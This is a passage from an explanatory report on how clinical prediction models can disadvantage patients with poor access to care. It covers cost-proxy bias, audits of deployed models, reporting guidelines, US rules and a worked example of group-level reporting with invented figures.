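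Predicting cost more accurately would make things worse for group B. A model that predicted cost perfectly would flag only the 100 patients in each group who cost $18,000. Those patients include everyone in A with at least six conditions, but only 100 of the 300 in B.

These spending figures are correct, unlike outcome records distorted by missed diagnoses and undertesting, so cleaning the data would not help. The distinction is less sharp for recorded diagnoses, which are also partly a stand-in for illness. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model trained on doctors' diabetes diagnoses underestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, with especially large errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

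### Race as the grouping, access as an explanation

Obermeyer and colleagues grouped patients by race and did not measure access. They give poor access as one of two main explanations for the lower spending on Black patients, even though every patient was insured. The other is how the health system treats Black patients, including discrimination and a lack of trust. They point to a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

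Barriers such as transportation are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If half of the Black patients and a quarter of the white patients had trouble getting care, that trouble would have to lower each affected patient's spending by $1,801 / 0.25, or about $7,200 a year, to produce a gap of $1,801. That is nearly as much as the average white patient's total cost of care, $7,540.

The same error can occur, regardless of race, whenever one group gets less care for the same illness, which is close to the definition of poor access. A model that predicts spending is therefore likely to rank patients who skip care below equally sick patients who don't. This error could be larger than the one between racial groups, because each racial group includes people with good and poor access. But some people who put off care end up in the emergency room or the hospital, and a large bill would raise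 their scores. Researchers could test this directly by comparing the health of patients who delay care with that of patients who don't but have the same scores.

### Retraining on other outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores in the one-third of the data kept for testing.

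| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness their highest-scoring patients account for, but the share of Black patients among those patients nearly doubles from one model to another. A developer comparing overall accuracy could easily see the choice of outcome as a minor technical decision.

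Predicting cost made some sense because the program was partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programs mainly prevent sudden deterioration and do not lower overall costs, which is a reason to predict avoidable cost or illness instead. Neither outcome measures how much a patient would gain from the program. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, but a patient who can't get to appointments may gain less than expected unless the program also helps with transportation.

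Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of conditions would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company then combined predicted health with predicted cost in a new index, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The result shows that the same inputs can produce a better ranking, but not whether patients' health improved. Undiagnosed conditions aren't counted, so the remaining gap could be larger than it looks.

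A guide that Obermeyer co-wrote, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), describes two kinds of algorithmic bias and identifies choosing the wrong target as by far the more common. It advises developers to focus on the target because a model trained to predict a biased stand-in will be biased whatever its inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies this advice. The study trained simple and complex models to predict future cost, then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. It concluded that when only a stand-in outcome is available, leaving out some inputs can make a model fairer and more accurate about need.

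In the two-group example, a model given past spending can predict that a patient in B with six conditions will cost $12,000, the same as a patient in A with four. A model given only the number of conditions predicts the average cost of $14,000 for everyone with six, and so ranks them above patients with four. This second model predicts cost less accurately but illness more accurately. Developers who can measure illness directly would still do better to train the model to predict it.

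### Audits of models in use

Few published audits of models in use report results by payer or access. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as one of the few evaluations of its kind with real-world application. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* states that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias.

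Gupta and colleagues audited a UC Davis Health model that helps care managers choose patients to contact. It predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays over the next 12 months. The researchers grouped 114,311 patients by the Healthy Places Index, a California rating of neighborhood conditions. The table gives the results for hospital stays in the lowest-rated and highest-rated quarters.

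| | Least healthy areas | Healthiest areas |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 27% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68% | 62% |

The model works equally well for both groups by AUC and better for patients from the least healthy areas by balanced accuracy, but its calibration is worse for these patients. At the same predicted risk, they had roughly 20% higher odds of a hospital stay than patients from the healthiest areas. The model flagged a larger share of their cases because their scores were higher overall, but those scores were still too low relative to everyone else's.

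Hospital stays and emergency visits are also stand-ins for need. They could understate it for people who avoid hospitals, or overstate it for people who use the emergency room because they can't see a doctor elsewhere. The health system had chosen this outcome in advance because it wanted to reduce unplanned visits. The analysis also dropped 21.6% of patients because of missing data. Patients without a neighborhood rating had no address on file, so the audit may have left out some patients with the least stable housing.

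*Evaluating equity in performance* reports results by payer for a model that predicts death within six months and is meant to prompt palliative care consultations. The model was less likely to identify patients who had Medicaid or no insurance information, although AUC and calibration showed no consistent differences. The study suggests this may be because these patients were younger. The validation was retrospective, so it could not show who received a consultation.

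Studies of deployment can also track what happens after a model flags a patient. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* summarizes a 2025 evaluation by Colacci and colleagues of CHARTwatch, which warns hospital staff that a patient may die or need intensive care. Sensitivity was similar for homeless and other patients. After deployment, the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether to attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. A test on old records could not have detected this increase. It shows that staff responded differently, but not that homeless patients fared better, and changes in mortality did not differ significantly between groups. Because the evaluation compared periods before and after deployment, other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

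A randomized trial gives better evidence of a system's effect. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Lee, Cato and colleagues, 2025) used data from such a trial in four hospitals. The warning system was associated with a 36% lower risk of in-hospital death among all patients, and a 58% lower risk among patients whose main language was not English. Clinicians opened its detailed predictions about equally often for all demographic groups. Language can be a barrier to care, but the study did not compare patients by payer or by whether they had delayed care.

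Using a model to assign help can also distort measures of its accuracy. Suppose 200 patients in a group would be hospitalized without help, and the model flags 100 of them for a program. If the program prevents 20 of those 100 hospitalizations, 80 of the 180 patients still hospitalized will have been flagged, and sensitivity will appear to fall from 50% to 44%. A program that helps only patients who can easily come in would make the model look worse for those with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large program effect on their health measures.

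No insurer appears to have published an audit by access group. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning for purposes such as detecting fraud and approving treatment in advance. KFF also reports that the Trump administration has reduced or eliminated equity requirements for AI in health care and is challenging state laws that impose strict bias audits. Further audits may therefore depend largely on companies and hospitals voluntarily opening their models to researchers. The hospital in the 2019 study supplied patients' health records along with the algorithm's scores, inputs and target outcome. The researchers needed all of these to trace the gap to the choice of outcome.

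## What to report for each group

A hospital or developer checking whether a model works equally well for patients with different access to care must decide which groups to compare and which results to publish. The main reporting guidelines call for results by subgroup but let researchers choose the subgroups. US rules also leave the choice open. The federal ban on discrimination in health care does not list insurance type or access to care, and the government is about to drop a requirement that software developers disclose how their models perform.

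### Reporting guidelines

The most detailed guideline is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues wrote it after two rounds of voting by researchers, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and patients (*TRIPOD+AI statement*, 2024). It replaces a 2015 checklist and puts much more emphasis on fairness. The table lists the items that matter most for access groups and gives an example of how a study of a diabetes model could answer each one.

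| Item | What researchers should report | Example for access groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3c | Known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups | Diabetes rates among people who delay care |
| 7 | Whether data preparation and quality checks were similar across groups | How often each group's records include care from other clinics |
| 8a | Whether outcome assessment was consistent across groups | The share of each group that had a blood sugar test |
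| 12f | Any updating of the model, overall or for particular groups | A correction to the risks of patients who delay care |
| 14 | Methods for addressing fairness, and the reasons for them | An access indicator among the inputs |
| 15 | The reasons for any thresholds | Whether every group has the same threshold |
| 20b | Patients, events and missing data, with differences across key demographic groups | The number of cases in each access group |
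| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Sensitivity in each access group |
| 25 | An interpretation that covers fairness | Whether a gap could come from missed diagnoses |

The checklist doesn't define "key subgroups". Its glossary lists age, race or ethnicity, sex or gender, and socioeconomic status among the traits on which a fair model does not discriminate. The checklist doesn't mention insurance or access to care, so a study that reports results only by age and sex can claim to have followed it. A separate checklist for abstracts includes performance with confidence intervals but not subgroup results, so a paper can leave a large gap between groups out of its abstract, which is the part most people read.

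Item 15 applies only to studies that develop a model. A hospital that tests a model it has bought can therefore follow the checklist without explaining its threshold, even though sensitivity and specificity depend on that threshold.

Collins and colleagues present the items as minimum reporting requirements and do not prescribe how to evaluate a model. The diabetes preprint by Zink and colleagues gave a confidence interval for each access group's sensitivity, as item 23a requires, but those intervals were more than ten times too narrow. Readers need something beyond these items to catch that kind of error.

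Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether a study's methods could have biased its results. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied the tool. The questions cover four areas: the participants and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. For the testing questions, any answer of "no" or "probably no" signals a high risk of bias in that area. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, a review of models for kidney injury in sepsis patients, adds that the tool includes criteria on algorithmic bias and on how well the data represent patients.

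The STANDING Together recommendations deal with access more directly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations, developed with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. They cover how the people who compile a dataset should document it and how developers should use it. Alderman and colleagues point out that barriers to health services keep underserved groups out of "real-world" datasets, and that small groups can disappear into categories such as "other". They want developers to test performance across groups, particularly those with worse health outcomes. This gives researchers a reason to include patients who delay care, which TRIPOD+AI does not. But they intend the recommendations to prompt inquiry rather than serve as a checklist, so developers have considerable freedom in how to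 respond.

FUTURE-AI (2025) is broader still. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries set out six principles, including fairness, and thirty practices covering design through monitoring. The practices include regular audits for declining performance and a log of the model's predictions and the clinical decisions that followed. A hospital that keeps such a log can repeat a subgroup analysis after every update. This matters because retraining can bring back a gap, as it did for Medicaid patients at Stanford.

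Researchers often do not fully follow these guidelines. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found key details missing from reports of prediction studies. For example, Zink and colleagues' preprint did not report calibration results or the number of cases in each access group. Lee and Jun reported both for people on South Korea's low-income program.

### US rules in December 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in certain health programs, including many that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it explicitly to "patient care decision support tools". *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, explains that the term covers any tool, automated or not, that a covered organization uses to support clinical decisions. A model that a clinic uses to choose whom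 to call about diabetes prevention would very likely count.

Covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools and take steps to reduce discrimination. They had to comply by May 1, 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that changing priorities and a reorganization at HHS had made future enforcement less clear. A federal court later struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but the others remain in force, according to the insurance broker Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026).

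The rule covers discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It does not list insurance type, income or trouble getting care. If a hospital finds that its model misses more cases among Medicaid patients, that alone does not show discrimination on a listed ground.

Some access groups overlap with the listed grounds. National origin includes limited English proficiency, which can be a barrier to care, and many Medicare patients under 65 qualify through disability. A gap that affects these patients could fall under the rule. To detect such a gap, a hospital would have to compare patients by language or disability as well as by payer.

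The second set of rules concerns transparency. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification program for health record software. The program is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required developers whose certified software includes a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". These cover the tool's intended population, training data, validation, performance and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists whether the tool uses demographic data or data on social conditions. The attributes were meant to let users judge whether a tool was fair, valid and effective,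 according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

A new rule, HTI-5, abolishes this requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarizes the proposed version, which would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule removes only 14 and leaves 39 untouched, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But it still removes the source attributes for predictive tools, as proposed, and it also ends developers' duty to manage those tools' risks. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements apply until then.

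According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians.

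ONC's third reason is weak for access groups because many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and the nondiscrimination rule doesn't list access or insurance. A hospital that wants results by access group will usually have to require them in its purchase contract or produce them itself. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 attributes into the contract and requiring them again with every update. A hospital could add a completed results table for its own access groups.

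### A results table for one model

The table below gives invented results for a diabetes model used by a clinic, which phones patients whose predicted risk is above 10%. The clinic sent all its registered patients a question about access to care and then followed them for two years.

| | Got care in time | Delayed or skipped care | Did not answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the past 12 months, did you delay or skip care you needed?" | No | Yes | No answer | |
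| Average age | 58 | 47 | 45 | 53 |
| Left out (no visit in the past two years) | 160 | 520 | 1,300 | 1,980 |
| Patients scored | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Recorded cases | 640 (8.0%) | 400 (10.0%) | 90 (4.5%) | 1,130 (8.1%) |
| No blood sugar result among the inputs | 9% | 27% | 48% | 20% |
| Blood sugar test during follow-up | 74% | 58% | 31% | 63% |
| AUC | 0.833 | 0.785 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
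| Sensitivity | 70.0% | 58.0% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Specificity | 80.0% | 82.0% | 88.0% | 81.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| Predicted cases | 656 | 292 | 104 | 1,052 |
| Recorded cases / predicted cases | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 1.07 |

A second table compares each of the other groups with patients who got care in time. The 95% intervals are in parentheses.

| | Delayed or skipped care | Did not answer |
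|---|---|---|
| AUC | −0.048 (−0.077 to −0.019) | −0.036 (−0.086 to 0.014) |
| Sensitivity, points | −12.0 (−18.0 to −6.0) | −20.0 (−30.9 to −9.1) |
| Specificity, points | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.6) | 8.0 (6.3 to 9.7) |
| Balanced accuracy, points | −5.0 (−8.1 to −1.9) | −6.0 (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Recorded / predicted cases, relative to the first group | 1.40 (1.25 to 1.58) | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |

The table should give the exact wording of any question used to define a group, because definitions of poor access vary so much. For groups based on insurance, it should show which groups include uninsured patients and patients with two kinds of coverage. For groups based on address, it should give the index and the cutoff.

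Patients who did not answer need their own column. If the clinic dropped them, the table would omit the group with the lowest sensitivity. If it counted them as having had no trouble, sensitivity in that group would fall from 70.0% to 67.5%, and the gap would shrink by 2.5 points. It is equally important to report how many patients were not scored. Of the 3,300 patients who did not answer, 1,300 were not scored because they had no recent visit, so the 50.0% sensitivity describes only those who had one.

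The table lists cases as well as patients because the precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases. Two more rows show how complete the inputs and the outcome data are. The group that did not answer has the lowest recorded event rate, 4.5%, and the model seems to overstate its risk slightly. But only 620 of its 2,000 patients had a blood sugar test, and without the testing row a reader would probably conclude that these patients were healthy. If 90 of the 1,380 untested patients (6.5%) also developed diabetes, the group would have 180 cases instead of 90, and the total would be 1.73 times the predicted number.

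A clinic that works down a single list should report both the AUC within each group and the cross-group AUCs. If the scores follow normal curves like those in the earlier examples, a case who delayed care outranks a non-case who got timely care in about 78% of pairs. A case who got timely care outranks a non-case who delayed care in about 84% of pairs.

The threshold should appear next to sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy makes comparison with other studies easier, but it should never appear without the two figures it averages. Here, a 12-point gap in sensitivity shrinks to a 5-point gap in balanced accuracy.

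If the clinic knows how many needless calls it would accept to find one case, it can also report net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is 35.6 per 1,000 patients who got care in time and 40.0 per 1,000 who delayed it. It is higher among patients who delayed care because more of them are cases, but it is a smaller share of the maximum possible for their group (40%, compared with 44% for patients who got care in time).

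Calibration shows whether the model overstates or understates risk. Among patients who delayed care, the model predicted 292 recorded cases of diabetes and there were 400, so it understates their risk. The ratio of these totals can hide errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for healthy patients and too low for sick ones. Collins and colleagues therefore recommend plotting predicted against observed risk. Here, the plot would show that patients who delayed care and had a predicted risk of 10% had an observed risk of about 14%.

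The second table gives intervals for the differences between groups because two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant. For patients who did not answer, the interval for the difference in AUC includes zero, so a developer who published only AUC could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the interval for the difference in sensitivity is far from zero.

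### Age and other differences between groups

Age may also help explain the sensitivity gap. In the table, patients who delayed care are 11 years younger on average, which tends to lower their scores. The clinic can compare patients of similar ages to see how much this matters.

| | Got care in time | Delayed or skipped care |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, under 50 | 77 of 140 (55.0%) | 110 of 220 (50.0%) |
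| Cases found, 50 and over | 371 of 500 (74.2%) | 122 of 180 (67.8%) |
| Cases found, all ages | 448 of 640 (70.0%) | 232 of 400 (58.0%) |

If the cases in the first group had the same mix of ages as those in the second, sensitivity in the first group would be 63.6%:

(0.55 × 55.0%) + (0.45 × 74.2%) = 63.6%

The gap would then be 5.6 points instead of 12.0, with an interval from about −1 to 12. Age accounts for more than half of the original gap, and the clinic can no longer rule out that it accounts for all of it.

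The clinic should publish both the 12-point gap and the adjusted gap. The 12-point gap is how much more often the clinic misses a case among patients who delayed care, whatever the reason. The adjusted gap is better evidence about whether delayed care itself is the cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' argument about missed disease implies that the 12-point gap matters even if age explains all of it.

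Adjusting for too much can also mislead. If the clinic compared only patients with equally complete records, the gap might vanish, but missing records are one way poor access does harm. Adjusting for age is reasonable because delaying care doesn't change a patient's age.

### Overlapping groups

Suppose the clinic had also asked about trouble paying for care. It could report a sensitivity of 58.0% for the 4,000 patients who delayed care and 56.7% for the 3,800 who had trouble paying, but 2,800 patients belong to both groups, so the two figures largely describe the same patients. It would be clearer to divide the patients into four groups that do not overlap: those who only delayed care, those who only had trouble paying, those who did both, and those who did neither.

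| | Patients | Cases found | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 7,000 | 398 of 560 | 71% (67 to 75) |
| Trouble paying only | 1,000 | 50 of 80 | 63% (52 to 73) |
| Delayed care only | 1,200 | 78 of 120 | 65% (56 to 74) |
| Both problems | 2,800 | 154 of 280 | 55% (49 to 61) |

The clearest gap is for patients with both problems. The intervals for the two middle groups are too wide to show whether either problem matters on its own.

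Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of groups, so the clinic would soon have too few cases in each. Five questions would create 32 groups, and the clinic's 1,040 cases among patients who answered would average about 33 per group. A reasonable compromise is to report the overlapping groups, show how many patients they share, and separate only the combinations that the clinic chose in advance. The standard error formula for a gap between two separate groups does not apply to groups that share patients. Researchers can instead resample whole patients and recalculate both results each time.

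### Small groups and privacy

Suppose only 120 of the clinic's patients are uninsured, and nine of them are cases. The model finds four of the nine, a sensitivity of 44%. A method suited to small samples gives an interval from about 19% to 73%. Common reasons for leaving this result out are that it is too uncertain to act on, that a reader could mistake it for a firm finding, and that the counts could identify someone. In a small town, a reader who knows one of the uninsured patients might work out that patient's diagnosis.

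The first two reasons are weaker than they look. A result that is useless alone can be useful when combined with others. If twenty clinics used the same model and threshold and each published a count such as "4 of 9", anyone could pool the 180 cases and estimate sensitivity to within about 7 percentage points. They could not do this if each clinic reported only "no significant difference". Publishing the interval beside the count also makes readers less likely to misread it.

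The privacy concern is more serious, and hiding one small number may not resolve it. If the clinic hid the count of 90 cases in the "did not answer" column but left the other columns, a reader could recover it by subtraction (1,130 − 640 − 400 = 90). The clinic would also have to hide a second number or the total. A better solution for very small groups is to send the counts to a trusted body that publishes only the sum for many clinics.

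Combining a small group with a larger one protects privacy too, but it can hide the small group's result. If the clinic added its uninsured patients to a Medicaid group in which the model found 130 of 200 cases, the table would show a sensitivity of 64% (134 of 209) and not the 44% for uninsured patients. Alderman and colleagues' warning about "other" categories applies to this kind of grouping. A clinic that has to combine groups should choose groups with similar access and name them all in the table.

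### Many comparisons

The more groups a clinic compares, the more likely it is to find a gap by chance. If ten groups do not really differ from the reference group, and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, this makes every interval about 43% wider. The 12-point sensitivity gap would then have an interval from 3.4 to 20.6 points, so it would remain statistically significant. The 6-point gap in balanced accuracy for patients who did not answer would have an interval from −1.9 to 13.9 points, so it would no longer be significant.

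Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the harm each kind of mistake could do. A false finding might lead a hospital to spend money rechecking a model that works well, while a missed gap can leave patients undiagnosed for years. The correction makes false findings rarer but missed gaps more common, especially in small groups, whose intervals are already wide. In an audit meant to find problems, it makes sense to publish uncorrected intervals, state how many comparisons the researchers made, and check any large gap in new patients. A study that claims to have established a gap needs a stricter standard.

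Choosing the main comparison in advance solves much of the problem. A clinic could decide before seeing the results to judge the model by the difference in sensitivity between patients who delayed care and those who did not. TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to state where readers can find the study protocol, or that none exists. Readers can use the protocol to check whether the plan changed. Choosing in advance also makes it harder for a developer to compute many measures and report only the one with the smallest gap.

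### Separate thresholds

Once a clinic finds that its model misses more cases in one group, it can lower that group's threshold. This is controversial because two patients with the same score would then get different treatment. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold in the example, again assuming normal curves. The last column gives the risk, based on recorded diagnoses, of a patient who barely qualifies for a call.

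| | Calls | Cases found | Specificity | Risk at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed care, original scores | 880 | 232 of 400 (58%) | 82% | 14% |
| Delayed care, corrected scores | 1,323 | 285 of 400 (71%) | 71% | 10% |
| Did not answer, original scores | 274 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 88% | 9% |
| Did not answer, lower threshold | 555 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 74% | 5% |

The case for a change is strong for patients who delayed care. The model understates their risk, so the clinic currently phones them only when their actual risk reaches 14%. Correcting the scores and keeping the 10% threshold would treat patients with equal risk equally. The 443 extra calls would find 53 more cases, a rate of 12%, which is better than the 10% the clinic accepts at its threshold. Lowering the threshold on the original scores would select the same patients, but correcting the scores would also give patients and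 doctors the right risk.

The correction lowers specificity to 71% for patients who delayed care. This is below the 80% for patients who got care in time because the model ranks patients who delayed care less accurately. The clinic would miss fewer cases but make more needless calls. Reducing both kinds of error would take better data. The clinic should test the correction on patients other than those whose data it used to calculate the correction. Under TRIPOD+AI, a study that tests a model should describe any such update and report the model's performance afterward.

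The threshold is harder to choose for patients who did not answer, because it depends on whether their recorded diagnoses are complete. If they are, the model's low sensitivity in this group mostly reflects low risk. Requiring equal sensitivity for all groups would then be a mistake, because raising it to 70% in this group would mean calling people with a 5% risk while ignoring people in other groups with a 9% risk. But if doctors missed a random half of the group's cases, the true risk at the lower threshold would be about 10%, and those calls would be as worthwhile as calls to anyone else. A rule based on recorded risk would wrongly leave these patients out.

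The clinic would also have to repeat its question regularly, because answers about the past 12 months go out of date. Section 1557 does not list delayed care as a prohibited ground of discrimination, but separate thresholds by race, sex or age would involve grounds that it does list.

To settle the question about patients who did not answer, the clinic could offer a blood sugar test to a random 300 of the 1,380 untested patients. If 6.5% of them had diabetes, the test would find about 20 cases, and the interval would run from roughly 4% to 9%. That would show that many cases were missing from the records, provided most of the 300 came in. If only half did, the clinic would again be missing outcome data for the people hardest to reach.
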